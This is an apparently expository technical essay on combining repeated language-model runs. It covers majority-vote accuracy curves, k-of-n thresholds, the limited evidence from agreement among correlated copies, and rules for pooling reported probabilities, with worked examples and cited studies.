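When a question has only two options, all the wrong runs vote for the same answer. Suppose that on six in ten of these questions, each run of a model has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and on the other four, a 40 per cent chance. The table shows the expected accuracy of a majority vote.

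| Runs in the vote | Accuracy on the easier questions | Accuracy on the harder questions | Accuracy on the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 69.2% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 29.0% | 69.6% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 24.7% | 69.2% |
| 31 | 99.99% | 12.8% | 65.1% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 2.1% | 60.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

The vote's accuracy rises up to seven runs and then falls. From 41 runs on, the vote is less accurate than a single run. The modal ceiling here is 60 per cent, and the vote of seven beats it by almost ten points, so "ceiling" is a slightly misleading name for the limit that the vote's accuracy approaches as runs are added.

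The turning point comes from what two extra votes can do. They can change the result only if the existing vote was decided by a single run. Either the right answer had lost by one and both new runs are right, or it had won by one and both new runs are wrong. When a vote grows from 2n + 1 runs to 2n + 3, the net change in the chance of a correct result is

C(2n+1, n+1) × [q(1 − q)]^(n+1) × (2q − 1)

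where q is the chance that one run is right and C(2n+1, n+1) is the number of ways to choose n + 1 runs out of 2n + 1. The last factor makes the change a gain when q is above one half and a loss when it is below. The middle factor determines how long the changes go on mattering. It is built from 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on the easier questions and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 on the harder ones, so the gains die out faster than the losses. Going from one run to three, the gain on the easier questions is three times the loss on the harder ones. At the next step it is twice the loss, then 1.33 times, and from seven runs to nine only 0.89 times.

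Adding one vote to an odd number of votes does not change the accuracy of the majority if a fair coin breaks ties. Liu proves this by imagining that the operator deletes one of the 2n runs at random. A clear majority survives the deletion, and a tie breaks either way with equal probability, as it would with the coin. Two runs are therefore as accurate as one, and eight as accurate as seven.

The effective number of runs, N_eff, applies to the share of correct runs and is a poor guide to the result of a vote. In the example, the correlation between two runs being right is 1/6, which makes unlimited runs equivalent to six independent ones. A majority vote of six independent voters who are each right 64 per cent of the time would be right 75 per cent of the time, but the copies' vote converges to being right 60 per cent of the time.

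### Rising and falling curves in practice

Chen, Davis and colleagues found such curves in real data (*Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, 2024). They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, answer four sets of multiple-choice questions. On high-school physics, the accuracy of the vote rose and then fell as the number of runs grew. The same happened on 500 factual claims from the AVERITEC dataset, where they tested votes of 2 to 1,000 runs.

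Chen and colleagues call a question easy if a vote of unlimited runs would get it right, and difficult if it would not. With the questions split this way, the smooth curves reappeared, rising on the easy questions and falling on the difficult ones. On one easy AVERITEC claim, a run was right 67 per cent of the time. On one difficult claim, a run was right 34 per cent of the time and gave the same wrong answer 56 per cent of the time. Under Nguyen and colleagues' bound, a vote of a hundred runs would be right on that difficult claim at most 6.5 per cent of the time. In slides on the study, Chen classes 53 per cent of the physics questions as easy and the rest as difficult, so a vote on those questions would end near 53 per cent accuracy.

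For a set with only two levels of difficulty, Chen and colleagues derive the best number of runs. If a share α of the questions has success rate p₁, above one half, and the rest have p₂, below one half, then whenever the curve rises before it falls the best number is about

2 × ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

With the numbers in the table, this comes to 7.4, which agrees with the peak at seven. In another variant tested, the model first checks each answer and discards those it judges to be wrong. The vote then converges to the most frequent answer among those that pass the check. On the physics questions, this curve had the opposite shape, falling before it rose.

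Real question sets contain questions at every level of difficulty. For two-option questions, Liu's analysis covers all these levels and assumes only that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. By de Finetti's theorem, an unlimited series of such runs behaves as if each question had its own fixed success rate q and the runs were independent given q. A question with a success rate of 70 per cent and one with 30 per cent then cancel out, because their average accuracy is 50 per cent at every number of votes. The whole curve of accuracy against number of votes depends on the imbalance left after this pairing. The effect of late votes depends mostly on the imbalance among questions with success rates near 50 per cent, since those take the most votes to settle.

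The accuracy of single runs is therefore a poor guide to where the vote will end. One of Liu's examples is a model that is always right on two thirds of its questions and right 25 per cent of the time on the others. Another model is always right on slightly under half of its questions and right 51 per cent of the time on the rest. Both are right 75 per cent of the time on a single run. As more copies vote, the first model's accuracy falls to 67 per cent, while the second's rises very slowly to 100. Liu also constructs a set of questions on which the vote's accuracy changes direction infinitely often as copies are added, although its rises and falls can never total more than 50 percentage points.

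This limits what an operator can learn from a pilot. Running the model J times on each of many labelled questions is enough to estimate the accuracy of any vote of up to J runs, but it gives no guarantee about larger votes. If every question had a success rate of 51 per cent, a five-run vote would be right 51.9 per cent of the time. With a success rate of 49 per cent, it would be right 48.1 per cent of the time. These results are easy to confuse in a small pilot, yet as the number of runs per vote grows, accuracy approaches 100 per cent in the first case and 0 in the second. An operator who plans to use 31-run votes should therefore test votes of that size.

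### How high the limit is

Bay and Yearick measured the modal ceiling on 500 competition mathematics problems, using 256 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, at temperature 0.8. A single run was right about 27 per cent of the time. The vote reached 45 per cent by about 64 runs and changed little after that. At least one of the 256 runs was right on 88 per cent of the problems, a figure that researchers call *coverage*. An operator can use coverage only with a reliable way to recognise a right answer, such as a test suite for a program.

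More than half of the runs were right on only 20 per cent of the problems. The other 25 points of the vote's accuracy came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but where its wrong answers were scattered enough that the right one was still the most common, as Wang and colleagues had predicted. On GSM8K, where Bay and Yearick used 10,000 runs per problem, single runs of the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct were right 77 per cent of the time and the vote 87 per cent. Every problem had at least one correct run (100 per cent coverage), but on about one problem in eight a wrong answer was the most common.

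Voting across repeated runs gained almost nothing on legal documents. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a statement follows from a contract, contradicts it, or concerns something the contract does not mention. Four systems answered the same request twelve times for each of 30 contracts, with one statement per contract. The researchers then averaged the accuracy of every possible three-run vote. Compared with single runs, voting changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points and took three times as many runs. For each contract, Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, gave the same answer all twelve times, so voting could not change its accuracy.

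On the remaining 93 contracts in the test set, Zhang and colleagues varied the request, for example by showing the model other statements alongside the one in question. Voting across the answers to these varied requests changed accuracy by between −1.02 and +0.36 points. Every confidence interval included zero, though the samples are too small to rule out a benefit of a point or two. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all twelve times on 76 contracts, of which 70 were right and 6 wrong, so a vote could affect only the other 17. Jev, a cheaper system built for choosing among fixed options, repeated the same wrong answer twelve times on 17 contracts, which accounted for 74 per cent of its errors.

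The mathematics and contract results are consistent with each other. On a typical mathematics problem, the small Llama model's answers varied as much as if about 13 answers were equally common. A vote therefore had many unlucky draws to correct, and the errors rarely agreed. The contract questions had only three possible answers, and a single run usually gave the most common one already. An operator can check for this without knowing any true answers by running the model twice on each question. If the two runs almost always agree, one run already gives nearly the same results as a vote among many copies would.

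### Attempts to override the vote

If the vote has settled on a wrong answer, more runs of the same kind will only confirm it. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three ways to overturn the vote, using three open reasoning models and 150 competition mathematics questions. They took a vote among 16 runs of a model, then collected eight more answers from one of three sources: more runs of the same model, programs that the model wrote and a computer executed, or a different model. If at least k of the eight agreed on an answer other than the winner, that answer replaced it. A *rescue* is a replacement that turns a wrong result into a right one, and a *regression* is the reverse.

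The original vote was right 78.4 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 runs in only 43 per cent of cases (confidence interval 32 to 56 per cent). In the other 57 per cent, even a perfect judge choosing among those answers could not have corrected the vote.

More runs of the same model changed few results when five or six of the eight had to agree, and none when seven or eight did. This is expected if the vote converges to the model's most likely answer. For example, if that answer has a 50 per cent probability on each run and the second most likely has 30 per cent, the second has a 6 per cent chance of getting five or more votes in eight new runs.

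Executed programs did better. Requiring five of eight to agree produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases, while requiring six produced 2.59 rescues and no regressions. The study cannot show whether running the code caused the improvement, because writing a program also changes how the model approaches the problem.

A more accurate helper model produced up to 9.04 rescues per 100 cases, but this doesn't show that combining the models is worthwhile. When the weakest model cast the original vote and either of the others helped, the combination was less accurate than a plain vote among the helper's own eight answers, so the weaker model's 16 runs cost money and made the result worse. No pairing was reliably better than its stronger member alone. Less accurate helpers caused more regressions than rescues when five or six of their eight answers had to agree. Under stricter rules,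 rescues outnumbered regressions, but all eight answers agreed against the vote on only two distinct questions.

### When one half is the wrong threshold

Many votes decide whether to accept something, such as a code change or a factual claim. A wrong acceptance may do much more harm than a wrong rejection, or much less, and a simple majority rule doesn't account for the difference. The alternative is a k-of-n rule, which accepts a case if at least k of the n votes are in favor.

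To find the best k, suppose five independent reviewers each approve 80 per cent of good code changes and 30 per cent of bad ones.

| Approvals out of 5 | Probability if the change is good | Probability if it is bad | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.2% | 135 |
| 4 | 41.0% | 2.8% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 20.5% | 13.2% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5.1% | 30.9% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 36.0% | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.03% | 16.8% | 0.002 |

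Accepting all the changes with a given number of approvals costs the share of bad changes, times the probability in the third column, times the cost of a false acceptance. Rejecting them costs the share of good changes, times the probability in the second column, times the cost of a false rejection. Accepting is therefore cheaper when the likelihood ratio exceeds

κ = (share of bad changes × cost of a false acceptance) / (share of good changes × cost of a false rejection)

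If good and bad changes are equally common and false acceptances are as harmful as false rejections, κ is 1 and three approvals are enough, which is the majority rule. If a false acceptance is four times as harmful as a false rejection, κ is 4 and the best rule requires four approvals. Its expected harm is 46 per cent lower than the majority rule's. If a false acceptance is only a tenth as harmful as a false rejection, two approvals are enough.

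For copies of one model, the convergence argument also applies when the rule requires a share t of the runs to approve, instead of one half. With unlimited runs, the rule accepts exactly those cases that the model approves in more than a share t of its runs. Changing t can help only if the runs disagree on some cases.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) tested threshold rules on 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models checked factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Cost ratios ranged from one quarter to four. The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases and measured the loss on the other half. The average loss was 60.25 with majority voting, 52.50 with thresholds chosen by cost as if errors were independent, and 50.77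 with thresholds that also took the measured correlations into account.

Most of the committees behind these averages combined different models. Repeated runs of a single model at temperature 0.7 had a median error correlation of 1.00, estimated for the underlying judgements rather than the yes-or-no votes. A majority vote of three such runs lowered the loss by only 0.001 on average, before multiplication by 100. Li and Hai prove that as this correlation approaches 1, every k-of-n rule behaves more and more like a single run.

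Shared errors can also make the likelihood ratio fall as approvals increase. Suppose that a common blind spot makes all five reviewers approve the same 5 per cent of bad changes. Each independently approves 26.3 per cent of the other bad changes, so the overall rate is still 30 per cent. Four approvals now have a likelihood ratio of 24, but five have a ratio of only 6.4, because a unanimous vote may come from the blind spot. With κ at 10, the policy with the lowest expected loss would accept a change with exactly four approvals and reject one with five, which no k-of-n rule can do.

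## What does agreement among copies show?

Unanimous agreement among copies of a model shows that the model rarely gives any other answer. How strongly this supports the answer depends on how often the copies would also agree on a false one. Copies often give the same false answer, which independent witnesses seldom do, so the first copy's answer provides most of the evidence and further matching answers add little. Disagreement among the copies is more informative, because it usually means that the model is unsure.

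### A guru and his followers

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in human experts. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a novice should choose between two specialists who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many others side with each. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru because they always share his opinion, but Goldman argues that hearing them gives a novice who has already heard the guru no further reason to change his mind.

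His argument uses likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim in dispute, X the event that one expert believes it, and Y the event that another expert does. The likelihood ratio of both beliefs together is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The left bracket is the value of X's belief alone, and the right bracket is what Y adds. If Y blindly follows X, Y believes H whenever X does, whether or not H is true. Both probabilities in the right bracket are then 1, so their ratio is 1 and even a thousand such followers would leave the odds unchanged. Y's agreement adds support for H only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

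In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof needs an unjustified assumption. People usually choose whom to follow, and if they tend to choose reliable gurus, a large following is some evidence for what the guru teaches, even though every follower merely repeats it. Jennifer Lackey (2013) argues that people who depend on one source can still listen to it critically. If each of them would have rejected a claim that clashed with what they knew, their agreement means that the claim has passed several checks. Zach Barnett proposes that if an observer could have known for certain in advance that two thinkers would agree, their shared belief is no more evidence than one of them holding it alone.

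An exact replay is a blind follower in Goldman's sense, but ordinary repeated runs are not, because no copy knows what the others answered and chance in sampling can make any of them dissent. Still, Coady's and Lackey's points do little to support treating agreement among copies as evidence. A copy does not choose its model, and although it works through the problem afresh, it does so with the same knowledge and blind spots as the others. A second run is somewhat more likely to agree with a right answer than with a wrong one, and the size of that difference determines how much evidence its vote adds.

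### What the second vote adds, and the tenth

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. Each run is right with probability 0.95 on 80 per cent of the questions and with probability 0.05 on the other 20 per cent. The observer cannot tell which kind a given question is.

One run is right with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. Two runs are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.7225, and both wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825. If they agree, their answer is right with probability 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.1825), or 79.8 per cent.

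| Agreeing votes | Probability that the answer is right | Probability if the votes were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| 2 | 79.8% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 79.99% | 97.4% |
| 10 | just under 80% | 99.9994% |

When ten copies agree, the odds that their answer is right are 4 to 1, but an observer who treated the votes as independent evidence would put them at about 177,000 to 1. More agreement makes a chance error less likely, but no number of votes can rule out that the question is one of the 20 per cent that the model consistently gets wrong.

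The right-hand bracket of Goldman's formula gives the same result one vote at a time. The second run agrees with the first 93.8 per cent of the time when the first is right and 79.3 per cent of the time when it is wrong. A second agreeing vote therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1.18, and a third by only 1.01. If the votes were independent, each would multiply the odds by 3.35.

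The observer cannot find this limit by counting how often the runs agree. In the example, two runs agree 90.5 per cent of the time. Two runs of a better model, one that is right with probability 0.95 on every question, also agree 90.5 per cent of the time, but when they agree, they are right 99.7 per cent of the time. On any question, either model gives one answer in about 95 per cent of its runs and the other answer in the rest, so the observer can tell the models apart only by testing them on questions with known answers.

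### Vote share as a confidence score

Real models also get questions on which their runs favor no single answer, and a split vote on these is a useful warning. Suppose five copies vote on 100 questions. Runs are usually right on 64 and usually wrong on 16, the same proportions as in the example, and on the other 20 each run is equally likely to be right or wrong.

| Result of the vote | Share of questions | Leading answer is right |
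|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 63.2% | 79.4% |
| 4 to 1 | 22.5% | 71.7% |
| 3 to 2 | 14.3% | 53.4% |

Operators commonly use the vote share as a confidence score. When the vote is three to two, the model is probably guessing. Requiring a unanimous vote excludes most of the guesses, but the copies still all give the same wrong answer on about 12 of the 16 questions that the model usually gets wrong.

Free-form answers need an extra step, because two runs can give the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published a widely used solution, *semantic entropy*, in 2024. The operator samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing. If s_c is the share of answers in group c, the score is −Σ_c s_c ln(s_c). Suppose the operator asks ten times where a scientist was born. If eight answers are Lyon and two are Paris, the entropy is 0.50. If the answers are ten different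 cities, it is 2.30, and the model is probably making the answer up. If all ten answers are Lyon, the entropy is 0, even if the scientist was born elsewhere.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that Tan and colleagues measured this weakness in 2025. They drew fifteen answers per question and separated errors that recurred in every sample from errors that varied. They measured semantic entropy by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy reached 0.88 on the errors that varied but only 0.46 on those that recurred every time. The recurring errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones.

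Runs can also agree for reasons unrelated to the content of the question. Althoubi cites a study by Ding (2026) in which shuffling the multiple-choice options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50 to 29 per cent. Some of the agreement before shuffling apparently came from a shared preference for a particular position in the list.

### Agreement on hard science questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested whether an operator can use agreement to decide when to trust a vote. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question in GPQA Diamond at least 64 times. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, with four options each. Voting *backfires* on a question if a vote of 64 runs is less likely to be right than a single run.

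Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 per cent for Llama. It still raised average accuracy, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama, because most of the losses were small and a few of the gains were very large. If a single run is right 20 per cent of the time and a wrong answer is the most common one, voting lowers accuracy by at most 20 points. If a single run is right 40 per cent of the time and the wrong answers are scattered, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points.

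Higher agreement did not reliably go with higher accuracy:

| Share of runs giving the leading answer | Leading answer right (Qwen) | Leading answer right (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50–75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75–100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

The Llama column is weak evidence because its 75–100% row contains only 35 questions and the model barely beat random guessing, which would score 25 per cent. In the Qwen column, the leading answer was right somewhat more often when agreement was strong, but it was still wrong almost half the time.

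Bahuguna then built a rule that draws eight runs, accepts the leading answer if at least six agree, and otherwise takes a vote of 64. Its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of always voting with 64 runs, though it needed only 63 to 71 per cent as many. One reason accuracy did not improve is that when six of eight runs agree, a vote of 64 will usually return the same answer. The rule can therefore save money but rarely correct a mistake.

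Another rule used *token entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next token, averaged over the whole response. It also made no appreciable difference to accuracy. Responses were about 600 tokens long on average and the answer was only one of those tokens, so the average entropy mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

These are small models without a reasoning mode, and GPQA was very hard for them. Bahuguna also cites a 2026 study of financial questions with much stronger models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were right about nine times in ten. The study compared answers to different wordings of each question, so the copies were near-copies. Sixty per cent of all errors occurred where at least 80 per cent of the answers agreed. So out of every 100 questions, about six had a consistent wrong answer and at most 90 had a consistent right one. Keeping only the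 questions with high agreement could therefore have raised accuracy from about 90 per cent to at most about 94.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi found that this makes their errors less varied, even though a longer chain has more places to go wrong. The main comparison ran two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model, with reasoning switched on and off, so each size had the same weights in both conditions. Four other models brought the total to eight model settings. Each setting answered 1,171 problems eight times, for 74,944 answers in all.

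The outcome measure was the *collision index*, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If n runs are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose five runs are wrong, with three answering 12 and two answering 15. The index is then (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. Althoubi averaged the index over all problems with at least two wrong runs.

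| Problem set | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. These cover only two models, and several of the differences are too uncertain to be convincing individually, so the evidence is that the index rose every time. The two modes also fail on different problems, because reasoning solves many of the easier ones. When Althoubi kept only the problems on which both modes had made at least two errors, the index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

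Reasoning also reduced the share of problems that most runs got wrong, from an average of 37 per cent to 14 per cent. Copies of a reasoning model are therefore wrong less often, but when two of them are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong in the same way.

Agreement still predicted correctness well across a mixed set of problems. For the 8B model with reasoning on, it had an AUROC of 0.918 on MATH-500 and 0.805 on the other sets. With reasoning off, the figures were slightly higher, at 0.952 and 0.869. Bahuguna's results look much worse largely because a set of hard questions contains few easy ones, on which runs agree and are right.

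### Giving confident copies more weight

A plain count treats careful and careless runs alike, so an operator might try to weight each vote by how confident the run seems. Althoubi tested seven such methods with all eight model settings and five problem sets, for a total of 280 tests. The confidence signals included the probability of the answer's tokens, the length of the response, and the model's own assessment of its answer. By chance alone, about 14 tests should look significant at the 5 per cent level. Only five did, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

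Weighting the votes changed the result in only 1.5 per cent of cases, and in those cases the weighted vote was right 56.3 per cent of the time. If eight runs split six to two, the minority answer can win only if the average weight of its two runs is more than three times that of the other six.

Bahuguna's data suggest why the weights seldom differ that much in the right direction. When a run of Qwen disagreed with the leading answer, it typically still favoured its own option by odds of at least 780 million to one when writing it. Correct runs were slightly more confident at that point when Bahuguna pooled all the questions, with 82 per cent having a very large margin, compared with 76 per cent of incorrect runs. But the difference disappeared among runs of the same question, which are the runs a weighted vote has to choose between.

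What a signal indicates can change with the model's settings. In the 8B version of Qwen3, a higher probability on the answer's tokens was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

Results are mixed when the model judges its own answers in a separate step. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) reports that a model with 1.7 billion parameters did this worse than chance. The quarter of its answers that it rated most likely to be true were right 32.1 per cent of the time, compared with 35.4 per cent for all its answers. But in *Score × Decoder* (2026), weights from self-verification gave the most accurate of the weighted votes. Weights based on the probability of the text were less stable, because a single run with an extreme score could decide the vote. Operators should test such weights against a plain vote on their own model and questions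 before using them.

### Polling copies for the truth

A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, but not the answers to many factual questions and forecasts. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether polling helps with these. Five open-weight models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, each answered 335 yes-or-no questions 25 times at each of two temperatures. The questions covered reading comprehension, common sense, expert knowledge, and events after the models' training.

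No voting rule improved accuracy consistently. On the reading questions, a majority vote of 25 runs raised one model's accuracy from 74.0 to 79.9 per cent, with a confidence interval of 72 to 88, and changed the other four by 2.2 points or less. On the forecasts, single runs and votes were both close to 50 per cent accurate. The study also reports that voting lowered the accuracy of three models by more than 20 points on the common-sense questions, which would require at least a third of the runs to have been right on the questions that the vote got wrong. The reported drop needs to be replicated, because such close splits are hard to reconcile with the stable answers elsewhere in the study, where changing the temperature altered the leading answer in only 2.9 per cent of cases.

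Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried the *surprisingly popular* rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017 for cases in which the majority is wrong. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer, and the rule picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted.

The standard example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80 per cent of people wrongly say yes and expect 95 per cent of others to agree. The remaining 20 per cent know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many people get this wrong, so they predict that 80 per cent will say yes. The average prediction is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92 per cent. Only 80 per cent say yes, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

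With language models, the rule did no better than a plain vote overall. The opposite of its answer was right on 80 per cent of the 35 expert questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take this as a sign that the rule's signal can favour the wrong answer. But single runs were right on only 10 to 28 per cent of these questions, so reversing almost any of the models' answers would have scored well. The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators accepted only questions that leading models of the time had failed.

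The rule needs an informed minority who can predict the majority's mistake. Copies of one model have no such minority, because a copy that happens to answer "no" has no information that the others lack. This study also used a separate prompt to get the models' predictions, so the predictions were not tied to any particular answer. For a set of copies, the rule therefore only compares how often the model answers "yes" with how often it predicts models will.

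An earlier adaptation of the idea had more success. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, looked for text that was surprisingly likely under a single model instead of asking for predictions. This raised accuracy by up to 24 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, are now old, and accuracy did not improve on every kind of question.

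### Using disagreement and calibrating agreement

An operator can use disagreement among copies to decide which answers to check first. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly asks a model for the nutrients in an ingredient. The system searches the web if the answers vary widely, and even if they agree, it checks them for contradictions, such as components that add up to more than the total.

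For 30 ingredients, the median error of a single answer was 38.5 per cent. Taking the median of 50 answers lowered this to 32.1 per cent. The full system, with its checks and web evidence, lowered it to 10.1 per cent and cost about $1 per ingredient, roughly seven times as much as asking once. Of the values that met the system's standard for agreement within 20 answers, 21 per cent no longer met it after 50.

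The operator can also use a pilot on labelled questions, like the one that measures the error correlation, to convert agreement into a probability. The operator groups the questions by vote share and records how often the leading answer was right in each group. The pilot needs the same number of runs per question as later use. In the five-copy example above, a unanimous vote would get a probability of 79 per cent rather than 100. If "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, the five votes together have a likelihood ratio of 79.4 / 20.6, or about 3.9. Multiplying the five votes' individual ratios, as if the copies were independent, would give about 102.

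The estimate needs a reasonable number of labelled questions. With 100 questions, about 63 would produce a unanimous vote, and the 79 per cent estimate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 1.6 points.

A calibration fitted to one model may also be badly wrong for another. Althoubi fitted a confidence score, based on agreement and five other signals, to Google's Gemma 3 models and applied it to Olmo 3, another open-weight family. The score differed from actual accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with 10 for a score fitted to Olmo itself.

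## How should the probabilities that copies report be combined?

A vote ignores how sure each copy is. If the copies report probabilities instead, an operator can combine them, but the result can depend heavily on the rule used. When ten copies all report 70 per cent, one common rule gives a combined forecast of 70 per cent and another gives 99.98 per cent.

The best way to combine the reports depends on the evidence behind them. When all the copies have read the same evidence, their reports differ only through sampling, and combining them can at best recover the model's average reported probability. That average may still be too moderate or too extreme. The operator can find this out only by testing the model on questions with known outcomes.

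### Six pooling rules

The *mean* of the copies' reported probabilities suits reports that scatter evenly around a central value. The *median* and the *trimmed mean* (here, the mean without the highest and lowest reports) limit the effect of a copy that goes badly wrong, for instance by misreading the question.

The *mean log-odds* averages on the log-odds scale. Each report becomes ℓ_k = ln(p_k / (1 − p_k)), and the average ℓ̄ turns back into a probability through

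p̂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ̄))

The mean log-odds, ℓ̄, suits reports that scatter evenly on the log-odds scale, where moving from 95 to 98 per cent is as large a step as moving from 50 to 72. *Extremised* mean log-odds multiplies ℓ̄ by a factor d, greater than 1, before converting it back to a probability. This assumes that the average is too close to 50 per cent by the same factor on every question.

The *product rule* treats every report as a separate witness and multiplies their likelihood ratios. If ℓ₀ is the prior in log-odds, then

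ℓ̂ = ℓ₀ + Σ_k (ℓ_k − ℓ₀)

The difference ℓ_k − ℓ₀ is the evidence that copy k has apparently found. The rule assumes that all copies started from the same prior and that, given the outcome, each copy's evidence is independent of the others'.

The table applies the rules to ten copies that agree and to five copies that report 60, 65, 70, 80 and 99 per cent. The extremising factor is √3, or about 1.73, and the prior is 50 per cent.

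| Rule | Ten reports of 70% | Reports of 60, 65, 70, 80 and 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70% | 74.8% |
| Median | 70% | 70% |
| Trimmed mean | 70% | 71.7% |
| Mean log-odds | 70% | 82.8% |
| Extremised mean log-odds | 81.3% | 93.8% |
| Product rule | 99.98% | 99.96% |

With a prior of 50 per cent, the product rule multiplies the odds by 7/3 for each report of 70 per cent, so ten reports give odds of about 4,784 to 1. But if the copies all read the same documents, the rule counts the same evidence ten times, when it should multiply the odds by 7/3 only once. With a prior of 90 per cent, the same ten reports would give a probability of 0.001 per cent, because the rule would count each one as fresh evidence against the claim.

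In the right-hand column, the copy that reports 99 per cent contributes more log-odds than the other four together. A copy that reported exactly 100 per cent would have infinite log-odds and would decide the result alone, so operators who average log-odds need to cap the reports. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) keeps its copies' probabilities between 2 and 98 per cent.

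Overcounting can also happen within a single run. In Murphy's system, a copy searches the web in up to ten steps and revises its probability as it goes. Murphy also tried calculating the revisions with a formula. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. The ratio of the two ratings, slightly adjusted to avoid dividing by zero, served as the likelihood ratio. Because successive search results overlap, Murphy multiplied each log likelihood ratio by a factor α, where 1 would count every result in full. Across eight versions of the calculation on 80 questions, the best α was never above 0.35, and in one version it was zero, which ignores the search results. The best version had a Brier score of 0.117, worse than the 0.088 for the copy's own running judgement, even though Murphy had chosen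 α on the same questions.

### Why the mean cannot do worse than a random run

Let the outcome o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let p̄ be the mean of the reports. The error of each report splits into two parts:

p_k − o = (p_k − p̄) + (p̄ − o)

Now square both sides and average over the N reports. The cross term contains the average of p_k − p̄, which is zero, so it drops out. Rearranging gives

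(p̄ − o)² = average of (p_k − o)² − average of (p_k − p̄)²

The left side is the Brier score of the mean. The first term on the right is the average Brier score of the individual runs, and the second is the variance of their reports. Statisticians call this identity the *ambiguity decomposition*. A variance is never negative, so the mean never scores worse than the runs do on average. This holds for every question and either outcome, even if the runs are correlated or poorly calibrated.

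Suppose two copies report probabilities of 60 and 80 per cent, so their mean is 70 per cent. If the event happens, the copies' squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, and the squared error of the mean is 0.09. If the event does not happen, the copies' squared errors are 0.36 and 0.64, which average 0.50, and the squared error of the mean is 0.49. In both cases, using the mean reduces the error by 0.01, which is the variance of the two reports.

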